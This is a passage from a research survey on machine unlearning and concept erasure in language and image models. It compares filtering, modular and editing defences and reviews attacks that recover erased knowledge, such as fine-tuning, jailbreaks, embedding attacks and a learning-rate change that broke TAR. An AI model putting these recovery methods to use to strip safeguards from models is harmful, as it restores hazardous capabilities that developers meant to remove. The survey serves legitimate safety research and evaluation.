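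To test resistance, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a large collection of biomedical papers. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed to predict unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Token filtering tries to hide individual medical words instead of dropping whole documents. The RMU column shows results for a filtered model that then went through RMU.

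| Parameters (millions) | Filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, while RMU added little at any size. The largest DETER model's loss on general text was almost the same as the unfiltered model's. Its loss on the correct answers to medical questions rose by 4.09, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone. On questions about biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, the loss rose by 0.59 with DETER and 0.44 with filtering alone.

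But these token counts are tiny. Filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel, and DETER after 2.09 million, which is 0.010% of what the model had trained on. Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million tokens, but the two studies measure different things. The DETER study tested how well models predict PubMed text, which gets easier as soon as a model learns how biomedical papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on WMDP questions, which require particular facts. The unfiltered model in the DETER study had also learned from educational web pages, so a model fine-tuned on PubMed had the advantage of training on the same kind of text as the test.

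The results on medical questions suggest that this matters. At the end of the attack, the DETER model still did worse on them than the filtered model, though it had long since matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text. But token filtering was just as resistant by then, so the twentyfold figure applies to one measure and one threshold.

DETER also shows that judging suppression only by the loss before a fine-tuning attack can favour the worse method. Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, which affect each new step. When the ordinary and reversed steps shared those averages, the loss on medical text rose sharply, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. In the smallest model, sharing the averages also raised the loss on biology text by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when Glarou and Jaggi kept them separate.

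### Removable compartments

Filtering produces a single model with a fixed gap in its knowledge. A company that wants to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models. Researchers at Anthropic earlier tried to avoid this with SGTM, which confines knowledge of a chosen subject to a part of the weights that the developer can remove. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a newer method, GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), which AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

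GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. On general text, the model learns in the usual way. On a virology paper, it can use everything it knows to predict the next word, but only the virology module learns from the result, because the general weights are frozen. The output of a layer's neurons can then be written as

$$\sum_{i \in G} a_i w_i + \sum_k s_k \sum_{i \in M_k} a_i w_i$$

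where $G$ is the set of general neurons, $M_k$ is the module for subject $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the developer leaves that module in and 0 if not. With four modules there are $2^4 = 16$ possible models from one training run. A company that publishes the weights has to delete the module first, since anyone could switch a disabled one back on.

In a test with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language, deleting a module removed the subject about as well as filtering its text out of training, with no loss of general performance. GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while a little fine-tuning undid an unlearning method applied after training. GRAM performed about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

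Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any production model, and isn't sure it ever will. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out tasks. Like filtering, GRAM depends on accurate labelling, because the general weights will learn from any virology text that the labelling misses. Some knowledge may also be too bound up with general knowledge for any method to separate, which Anthropic considers an open problem.

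### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has since tried filtering on a much larger model and a different kind of target. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters and downloadable weights, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed both. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company kept the general coding material.

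Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without those cuts, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, the version without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

Removing the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the uncut version's gain over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points). The result may still count as a success by Moonshot's own standard, because its stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that push the limits of what hackers can do. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, which falls between the released version's 81% and the uncut version's 90.5%.

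Part of the explanation may well be that hacking is a skill a model can keep without the relevant facts. But the test also gave the model the program's source code and a short hint, which supplied some of the information that a filter might have removed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also did well when the prompt contained the information they needed.

But Moonshot didn't filter from the beginning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. K3 may have held useful knowledge despite its low score, because a model may learn facts before it learns to use them. The filter may also have missed relevant material, and a test on which one version already solves nine tasks in ten leaves little room to show a difference. Retraining K3 from scratch without any security material would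 show how much of the remaining 81% depends on what the earlier model knew, but few companies would pay to train a second model of that size for this purpose.

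## How soon recovery attacks followed each method

Retraining on filtered data is so expensive that most developers will probably keep editing finished models. But for most of the best-known editing methods, other researchers took no more than nine months to publish a way to recover the erased material.

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich trained a language model to forget the Harry Potter novels. Lynch, Guo and colleagues found in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) that the model still had much of that knowledge. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model to resist fine-tuning. *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, a defence that replaces a model's activations on harmful requests with noise. Qi, Wei and colleagues broke both the same year in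 *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) broke SEAM, a 2025 defence against harmful fine-tuning.

The table gives the month in which each method and each attack first appeared online.

| Method | Posted | Recovery | Posted | Months between | Access used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | March 2023 | Pham and colleagues | August 2023 | 5 | Input embeddings |
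| UCE | August 2023 | Pham and colleagues, revised version | Autumn 2023 | Weeks | Input embeddings |
| Who's Harry Potter | October 2023 | Lynch and colleagues | February 2024 | 4 | Prompts, activations, weights |
| RMU | March 2024 | Łucki and colleagues | September 2024 | 6 | Activations, weights |
| RepNoise | May 2024 | Qi and colleagues | December 2024 | 7 | Weights |
| TAR | August 2024 | Qi and colleagues | December 2024 | 4 | Weights |
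| STEREO | August 2024 | Lu and colleagues | May 2025 | 9 | Partly generated images |
| ELM | October 2024 | Che and colleagues | February 2025 | 4 | Prompts, activations, weights |
| SEAM | 2025 | *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* | May 2026 | 5 to 16 | Weights |

Seven of the nine gaps are between four and nine months, with no clear difference between image generators and language models. The gap for UCE was only weeks because Pham and colleagues already had a working attack and added UCE when they revised their paper. The STEREO row is a partial recovery, since the erased model completed only about a fifth of the pictures recognisably.

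Some of the gaps should arguably be shorter, because the RMU paper itself reported that fine-tuning restored the model's cybersecurity score, and Łucki and colleagues cite a 2024 version of the study by Che and colleagues. Posting dates also include the time it took to run and write up the experiments, so they are a poor measure of how long an attack takes.

### Forgetting Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, wanted Llama 2 to behave as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. Training the original model had taken more than 184,000 GPU-hours, and their edit took about one. For each word in the books, they needed a plausible alternative that a model not trained on them might have predicted, because reversing the training on the books didn't work well. If a character says "My name is Harry", for example, penalising the last word mostly damages what the model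 has learned about the phrase "my name is".

One source of alternatives was a second copy of the model, which they trained further on the books. Let $v_b$ be the original model's scores for each possible next token and $v_r$ the scores from the further-trained copy. The new scores are

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_b - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_r - v_b)$$

where ReLU keeps increases and turns decreases into zero, and $\alpha$ was 5. Suppose the extra training raises the score for "Ron" from 10 to 12 and lowers the score for "Tom" from 6 to 5. The new score for "Ron" is $10 - 5 \times 2 = 0$, while "Tom" stays at 6 and becomes the target. ESD had used a similar subtraction seven months earlier, with a prompt in place of the extra training.

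This formula does little when the original model is already almost certain of the next word, because more training barely changes the scores. Eldan and Russinovich therefore had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with a generic substitute for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They ran the original model on the text with these substitutes and adjusted its predictions with the formula. They then trained the model to make the adjusted predictions on the unaltered text, and about 150 steps were enough.

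Eldan and Russinovich tested the result with 300 prompts that invited the model to reveal knowledge of the books, and GPT-4 graded the answers. The resulting Familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on general benchmarks fell by no more than 2.6 points. They warned that prompts like these could miss more adversarial ways of extracting the knowledge, and they released the model so that others could try.

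Lynch and colleagues ran eight tests on the released model. Even before any attack, they found that its Familiarity score was only 77% below the original model's, while the first paper reported a 98% drop. They used a later version of GPT-4 as the grader, which may explain some of the difference.

| Test | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Still less familiar with the books than the original, though both models did badly |
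| Two jailbreak prompts | Modest rise in Familiarity |
| Opening lines or a plot summary in the prompt | Rise in Familiarity |
| Fine-tuning on sentences from the first three books | With 8,000 sentences, Familiarity close to the original model's |
| Trivia questions | About as good as the original, and better on short answers |
| Linear probes on the activations | As accurate as on the original for easy questions, slightly worse for hard ones |
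| Comparison with the original model told to act ignorant | Lower Familiarity than the original with that instruction |
| Related subjects | Familiarity fell in four of five, including English mythology |

The trivia result is the most damaging. The familiarity score rises when the model uses names and terms from the books, and the training had taught it to avoid these when continuing a story, but it could often still answer direct questions about the books.

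The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence, because a model can learn a good deal about Harry Potter from 8,000 sentences of the novels. A later study, *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025), included a model pretrained without the series, which is a useful comparison for this kind of test.

Other researchers found leaks at around the same time. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) audited the model in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* and found it could still output related copyrighted content. In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), the model named Harry's best friends as Sarah and Tom when asked normally, but as Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger after an attack on its input embeddings. *The Boy Who Survived* followed in March 2024, also reporting that the books were harder to remove than the first paper had suggested.

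### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that an attacker has the weights and can afford, say, 500 steps of fine-tuning. TAR prepares a model for this by attacking it during training. It begins with an unlearning stage similar to RMU. It then simulates short fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps, measures how the attacked model behaves on hazardous text, and adjusts the starting weights so that such attacks achieve less. This cycle runs 750 times. The quantity to minimise is

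$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after an attack and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The first loss is low when the attacked model spreads its predictions on hazardous text evenly over all tokens. The second preserves the model's behaviour on everything else. Tracing exactly how each starting weight affects the outcome of 64 training steps may not be feasible, so TAR treats an attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

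Tamirisa and colleagues first tried a loss that made the attacked model's predictions wrong. The model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then recovered. A loss that aimed for evenly spread predictions seemed to block the attacker throughout the attack.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR cut the WMDP biology score from 70.5% to 28.1%. After the fine-tuning attacks, the score averaged 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU. But TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score, excluding related subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

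According to Qi and colleagues, the paper by Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tested 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues used the released model and original code with as few changes as possible. They first repeated three of the published attacks five times each, varying only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed and that the third brought the score to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack passed 60%, which matters because an attacker can repeat a failed attempt.

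Qi and colleagues then found that some runs failed because the gradients in the first few steps were so large that ordinary updates wrecked the model. Raising the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, and lowering it afterwards, prevented this and made the attack reliable. The released model therefore still seems to have depended on early disruption, the weakness that the change of loss was supposed to fix.

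These attacks trained the model on the forget set for 1,000 steps, so they may have taught it some of the answers. Fine-tuning on the biology retain set also restored most of the score, which is better evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

Qi and colleagues also objected to reporting an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of these were the same kind of fine-tuning on one dataset with different settings, and only two used low-rank adapters, which largely broke TAR in the original tests too. If 26 attacks leave a model at 30% and two bring it to 65%, the average is 32.5%, but an attacker will use one of the two that reach 65%.

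The original tests had also missed some of the damage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. The model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests, and its compliance rate on one benchmark rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

RepNoise had similar problems. At two of the learning rates used in its original tests, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples also restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions.

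Tamirisa and colleagues have since revised their paper. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps, count 26 attacks, and cite Qi and colleagues.

### Why the attacks came so quickly

The attackers could download most of what they needed. Where possible, Pham and colleagues used erased models that other teams had released. The Harry Potter, RMU and TAR models were also public, and TAR's critics could use its code to rerun the original attacks almost exactly. The attacks needed little computing power, and Lynch and colleagues did their fine-tuning on a single graphics card.

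Most of the attack tools were also older than the defences. Low-rank adapters date from 2021 and Textual Inversion from 2022. Pham and colleagues ran the standard version of Textual Inversion against both ESD and UCE, and Łucki and colleagues mostly made small changes to known jailbreaks. The designers of these defences could probably have run at least the simplest of these attacks before publishing.

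The first tests of each method closely resembled its training. ESD learned to avoid a concept's name, and its designers tested it mainly with prompts that named or described the concept. The Harry Potter model learned to avoid the vocabulary of the books, and its Familiarity score measured use of that vocabulary. TAR trained against short fine-tuning attacks, and most of its test attacks were variations on one kind of fine-tuning. Lynch and colleagues reviewed 17 earlier studies related to language-model unlearning and found that none had tried a jailbreak or another language, and only one had tried fine-tuning. The next team could therefore start with easy attacks that nobody had tried.

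### How representative the broken methods are

Successful attacks are easier to publish than failed ones, and the table omits methods that nobody has attacked. We therefore can't use it to estimate what share of all defences fail.

Studies that test many methods together are more useful for that. Pham and colleagues, for instance, tested every erasure method for Stable Diffusion that they could find and recovered erased concepts in each case. Some standard tests of this kind now exist for language models. *TamperBench* (2026) applies nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tries several jailbreaks on five unlearning methods, including RMU and ELM, and scores each method by the jailbreak that works best against it.

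Recovery attacks can work much better against some unlearning methods than others. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had one language model write and refine prompts to extract answers from another. On 100 WMDP biology questions, the attack's success rate rose from 32% to 93% against a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know, but only from 21% to 31% against GradDiff.

The 93% probably overstates how much knowledge survived. The attacking model was given the right answer and could try up to 4,220 prompts per question, and some prompts might push a model that was only guessing towards the right letter. GradDiff's apparent strength is also doubtful, because another Llama model unlearned with GradDiff scored no better than chance on MMLU.

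A more serious objection is that most of the attacks in the table need access that customers of a company's service don't have. RMU's designers assumed that attackers could only use the model through such a service, so the attacks by Łucki and colleagues don't show that RMU fails in that setting.

Prompts alone can recover some material, though. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that simple prompting raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750% for RMU and another method, LLMU. The starting score must have been very low, since a model that starts at 25% can improve by at most 300%. Łucki and colleagues describe the recovery as moderate. Some companies also let customers fine-tune models they can't download, so outsiders can use one of the strongest attacks without having the weights.

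A defence that only delays an attacker may still be worth having. Qi and colleagues mention the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. TAR resisted attack for longer than RMU in the tests by Rosati and colleagues, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained resisted for even longer.

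## How a visual concept differs from a skill that depends on knowledge

Recovery attacks appeared as quickly for image generators as for language models, but researchers in the two fields were often trying to erase very different things. One of the ten objects in the standard erasure tests for image generators is a golf ball, a small white sphere with dimples. A language-model researcher might instead want to erase the ability to find flaws in software. To find one, a model has to combine knowledge of programming languages, operating systems and common mistakes, and work out what a program will do with input its author never expected.

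In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Barez, Fu and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which emerges when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from several fields. They expect capabilities to be spread more widely through the weights and therefore harder to remove. They think unlearning suits privacy requests best, because someone can identify the data to remove. They argue mainly from examples, so the contrast needs checking against experiments on both image models and language models.

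### Telling whether erasure worked

A picture either shows a golf ball or it doesn't, so a tester can generate 500 pictures, run a classifier on them and check the doubtful ones by eye.

A single answer can't show whether a model is able to find software flaws. The tester has to give the model real programs, tools and time, and count how many flaws it finds. When the model fails, the cause may be a missing fact, a reasoning error, a time limit or general damage from the unlearning. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP are much easier to run, but Cooper and colleagues point out that these tests leave out open-ended reasoning, in which the model works from extra information the user supplies.

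This difference is partly in the effort that checking takes, which varies within each field. Exploiting software flaws is among the easier skills to check, because an attack on a test program either works or fails. Moonshot could therefore measure how much of this skill Kimi K3.1 Pro had lost through filtering. Checking a plan for a biological experiment could require a laboratory. In images, an artist's style is harder to judge than a golf ball, and researchers have relied on people's ratings of similarity. In both fields, a model that fails a test may still retain the target.

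### Where the harm lies

A sexual image of a real person can harm that person simply by existing and circulating. If a generator never produces such an image, that harm doesn't occur. A description of a software flaw does no damage until someone acts on it, and the same description could go to a thief or to the program's maintainers, who would fix the flaw.

Cooper and colleagues argue that unlearning can't control what people do with a model's outputs. They imagine a user who already has most of a dangerous recipe and needs only one harmless-looking detail or an explanation of a confusing step. Whether the answer is dangerous depends on what that user already knows, and developers can't account for that by changing the model's weights.

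The distinction between harmful outputs and harmful uses doesn't exactly match the one between pictures and text. A language model that repeats someone's medical record does harm directly. Some pictures are a problem only in certain uses. Cooper and colleagues note that someone who generates an image of Mickey Mouse and keeps it private is unlikely to face liability under US copyright law, and that parody can be lawful.

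How deep erasure has to go also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* gives the weakest meaningful defence for each type of target. For copyrighted text, it is stopping the model from reproducing the text. For personal data, it is weakening the model's internal representation of the data, and for hazardous knowledge, it is true forgetting. The last requirement seems right for a model that anyone can download, but it may be too strict for one that stays on a company's servers.

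### Rebuilding a target from permitted facts

Suppose a model has forgotten that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross, but still knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use this invented family to show how a deleted fact can remain available by deduction. Let $K$ be the facts the model knows, $U$ the facts it has unlearned and $R$ a set of rules, such as "if a woman's husband is a child's father, the child is hers". If $\Omega$ stands for everything that follows from some facts and rules, the model has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ only when

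$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

That rule holds in the researchers' invented world of 100 people, 400 family relationships and 48 rules, though real families would break it fairly often. The researchers tested four unlearning methods on four language models, removing a single fact at a time. The methods removed the target fact well, but they either left enough related facts to deduce it or erased more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

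Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, looked for a way to block the deductions while removing fewer facts. In the Harry Potter novels, a model can work out that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings through their father, Arthur, or their mother, Molly. Each route needs two facts, so removing either one breaks it. For example, the model's confidence might be 0.9 and 0.8 in the two facts about Arthur, and 0.7 and 0.95 in the two about Molly. If each fact is weighted by the model's confidence in it, the removal with the lowest total weight that blocks both routes takes out the facts rated 0.8 and 0.7. Their total is 1.5, compared with 3.35 for all four.

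The researchers searched for such routes by questioning the model and reading related names from its middle layers. They then unlearned 100 facts about the novels in three ways: the target facts alone, the targets with every supporting fact they found, and the targets with only the minimum cut. The table shows results for NPO with a retain loss on two models. The route score is 1 if the model gets any fact on a route wrong. Otherwise it is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the route's weakest fact, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 scores 0.25.

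| Facts unlearned | Gemma 4 31B: route score | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B: MMLU | Qwen3.5 27B: route score | Qwen3.5 27B: nearby answers unchanged | Qwen3.5 27B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 76.2% | 0.555 | 94.8% | 81.6% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 19.6% | 74.8% | 0.947 | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Targets and cheapest cut | 0.583 | 84.4% | 75.8% | 0.883 | 89.1% | 81.6% |

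On Gemma, unlearning every supporting fact changed four fifths of the model's answers about nearby facts but barely changed its MMLU score. Unlearning only the minimum cut avoided most of that damage but left many routes to the target fact open. The minimum cut worked much better on Qwen with this unlearning method. With plain gradient ascent on Qwen, however, it raised the share of unchanged answers only from 70.7% to 74.5%.

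The route score measures whether the supporting facts survive, but not whether the model would combine them. Wang, Niu and colleagues also chose the targets with the most supporting routes, which makes this a hard test. Even so, the test concerns family trees, where their search found about 14 usable routes per target in Gemma and 26 in Qwen. The average route score on Qwen fell from 0.99 to 0.73 as the number of targets rose from 50 to 200. The ability to find software flaws has no such list of routes, and its supporting facts include most of programming.

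Barez and colleagues give this example of a model that reconstructs an exploit from basic programming concepts. They also suggest that blocking one route could lead a model to another that is harder to detect. They report no experiment on either point, but a result for simpler facts makes the first more plausible. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested unlearned facts with questions that required six kinds of reasoning. For example, they asked on which continent a man held citizenship, so the model had to recall his country without being given its name. After unlearning with NPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell by 71.9% on direct questions but only 26.8% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false conclusion.

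Unlearning wasn't always least effective on the same kind of question. With RMU, the same model's accuracy fell by only 22.0% on direct questions but by 81.3% on questions it had to solve by elimination. It presumably still knew many of those facts but had become worse at reasoning with them, so a low score on a complicated question isn't good evidence of forgetting either.

### Unlearning in reasoning models

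Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and erased material can also appear there. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to two such models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Final-answer accuracy on WMDP fell to about 31% for both. But a language model acting as judge found relevant information in 19.7% of the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning and 31.2% of the 14-billion-parameter model's. Forcing the smaller model to begin with an empty reasoning section reduced its figure only to 18.9%.

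R²MU has the model reason about pieces of the forget set, then pushes the activations for that reasoning towards a random vector, as RMU does for the text. A second new loss preserves the activations on worked mathematics problems. The share of reasoning that leaked fell to 1.0% on one model and zero on the other. On the larger model, average accuracy on three difficult reasoning tests was 65.7% before unlearning, 48.9% after RMU and 63.0% after R²MU. Without the mathematics loss, the smaller model scored zero on all three tests.

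The leakage figures are hard to interpret because the judge counted as leakage any reasoning that supported the right option or ruled out a wrong one. If a model had no relevant knowledge and its reasoning supported an option at random, it would support the right one a quarter of the time. Some of RMU's apparent leakage may therefore be chance. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) warns more generally that measurements of unlearning in reasoning models can be confounded, though it accepts that several 2025 studies had found such leaks.

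Wang, Fan and colleagues didn't test R²MU against attacks or further fine-tuning, so the method may only have suppressed the reasoning. *REDaCT* (2026), which introduces a newer method, defines the problem as keeping the model from revealing the forgotten information in its reasoning or piecing it together there.

Image generators can rebuild an erased concept from parts too. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) defines a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. A model that loses "tiger" but keeps "zebra" still has the concept of stripes. The paper is about language models, but the example works at least as well for image generators. A generator that no longer responds to "golf ball" may well draw one if the prompt describes a small white ball with dimples.

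The user has to know what to describe, though. Someone who wants a picture of a golf ball knows what one looks like, but someone who asks a model to find a software flaw doesn't know where or what the flaw is. The model has to work that out, and a reasoning model can try many combinations of permitted facts without further help.

### Supplying what is missing

Shumailov and colleagues use the word "ununlearning" for putting the missing knowledge back through the prompt. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $\hat X$ the questions it should no longer be able to answer. Their claim is that, for a suitable prompt,

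$$\hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X) \approx M(\hat X)$$

This applies even to a model that never saw the forbidden material, since it can still learn a definition or fact from the prompt and reason with it. Shumailov and colleagues argued this without measurements, but their prediction later largely held for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* when the prompt contained the missing abstract.

People who ask a model to find flaws in a program normally include the code in the prompt. The model therefore still has the most important information after a developer erases facts about past attacks. To remove its skill at finding flaws, the developer would have to damage its ability to reason about code it is given.

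For an image generator, the nearest equivalent to pasting a paragraph into a prompt is supplying a reference picture, though neither of these methods quite matches it. The noise searches in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* start from a reference picture but mostly reproduce it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) used DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on example images and attaches their subject to a rare new word. This restored erased concepts, but only by changing the weights.

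The value of a reference also depends on the target. An attacker who has a photograph of a golf ball gains little from generating another, but one who has ten paintings by a living artist could gain a great deal from generating an eleventh in the same style. Supplying examples of a style to an image generator is fairly similar to supplying code to a language model, because in both cases the model adds something the user couldn't easily produce alone.

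Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter prompts and answers no matter what they do to the weights. Filtering isn't reliable for a model that anyone can download.

### Overlap with legitimate use

Few users would mind if an image model could no longer draw golf balls. Erasing them might also damage the model's images of table-tennis balls, but a better method could avoid this because the two objects look different. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), attempts to blend concepts gradually produced less smooth changes for "golf ball" than for some other concepts, which hints that golf balls are fairly distinct.

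In software security, a defender who reviews code for flaws uses the same skill as an attacker, so even a perfectly precise unlearning method would remove that skill for both. Barez and colleagues add that a model without detailed knowledge of vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them. A coding assistant that lacks this knowledge could write less secure programs, and unlearning meant to prevent cyberattacks would then make some of them easier. Barez and colleagues see a need for controls on who can use the knowledge, and removable compartments are based on the same reasoning.

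Biology falls between these cases. Much of virology is useful for vaccines and medicine, but some details have few legitimate uses outside a few laboratories. A developer might be able to remove those details with an acceptable loss of useful knowledge, if someone can define which details to remove. *DUET* (2026), which presents another unlearning method, calls the boundary between forgetting and retaining a significant challenge, particularly for methods that define it only through examples.

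Image concepts overlap too. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found that erasing one concept degraded pictures of similar ones. Nudity is the clearest example of overlap, since a generator needs to represent bodies to draw swimmers, medical illustrations or people in ordinary clothes.

### An image concept is more than a word

Image erasure is more complicated than the contrast between golf balls and software flaws suggests. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, argue that a name represents even a concrete object badly. A banana is also "a yellow fruit that monkeys love", and Barack Obama is also the first Black US president. When they added random noise to a prompt's encoding, the generator usually still drew the concept. Names can also cover too much, since the encodings of "man" and "woman" overlap so heavily that erasing "man" damages "woman".

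Their method, Diversified Unlearning, treats a concept as a distribution of prompts. Let $c_e$ be the concept to erase, $c_a$ a neutral substitute and $c_i$ a context drawn from a collection. Leaving out the image and the denoising step, the main loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\|\epsilon_{\theta}(c_i + c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_i + c_a)\|^2\right]$$

where $\theta^*$ again stands for the original weights. To erase Obama, training makes the prediction for "Barack Obama waving" match the original model's prediction for "a man waving", and repeats this for other actions and settings. The context is the same on both sides, so the model has less reason to lose the waving along with the person.

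This didn't work directly for methods that edit only cross-attention, because they tended to erase the context too. For those methods, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues instead blended the context into the encoding of the concept's name. They tested both versions as additions to existing erasers, on celebrities, objects, copyrighted characters, nudity and styles. For celebrities, the erasure score improved by roughly 50%, and the edited models also resisted three kinds of recovery attack better. More varied training prompts helped, but someone still has to choose the contexts, and no collection covers every way of asking for a concept.

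Some hazardous knowledge is narrower than many image concepts. A developer could list the contents of one restricted document, but no short list defines Impressionism. Removing a few details might also be enough to stop a particular plan.

### From narrow to diffuse targets

Breadth therefore varies within both fields, so one scale for both is more useful than a division between pictures and text. Barez and colleagues describe a similar progression for language models. It runs from identifiable training data, through general knowledge and knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, to capabilities that can't be traced to particular examples. The table extends this progression to image generators. The placements are approximate, and a target can be narrow in one respect and broad in another.

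| Breadth | Image generator | Language model | What has to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A logo, golf balls | One date, one restricted document | Something a developer can list or show |
| Moderate | A celebrity's face, one painter's style | The Harry Potter novels | A pattern that recurs across many examples |
| Broad | Churches and everything that resembles them | Virology | A subject that shades into its neighbours |
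| Diffuse | Nudity, gore | Finding software flaws | A combination of parts the model needs for other work |

Results from training on filtered data fit this scale fairly well, though the filters varied in quality. Filtering kept precise biological facts out of a language model, but it left much of Stable Diffusion's ability to generate nudity and most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

Edited models follow the scale less closely. *Obliviate* was much less effective on gore than on a logo, as expected, but it also worked well on nudity. Single dates are about as narrow as a target can be, yet they mostly came back in Deeb and Roger's test. A narrow target is easier to specify, and erasing it should do less damage elsewhere, but the usual short round of training can still leave it in the weights.

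The scale also affects which image results are relevant to hazardous skills. Nudity is a closer parallel to finding software flaws than golf balls are, because nudity and finding flaws both combine parts that have many ordinary uses. Erasing golf balls cleanly is much more like deleting a fact than removing a skill.

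## Which evaluation lessons reached language-model unlearning

A developer who claims to have erased golf balls from an image model has to test the result in much the same way as one who claims to have erased hacking skills from a language model. Image researchers had a head start. Pham, Marshall and colleagues had broken seven erasure methods by the autumn of 2023, months before RMU appeared. Language-model researchers still seem to have developed most of their tests independently, and they were first with some of them.

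The table dates each lesson by its earliest clear example in the main studies from each field. The last column is a judgement based on dates, citations and shared researchers.

| Lesson | Image generators | Language models | Likeliest connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test beyond the training prompts | March 2023, Gandikota and colleagues | 2022, a study listed by Lynch and colleagues | Separate origins |
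| Search for inputs with full access to the model | August 2023, Pham, Marshall and colleagues | February 2024, *Soft Prompt Threats* | Images first, no sign of influence |
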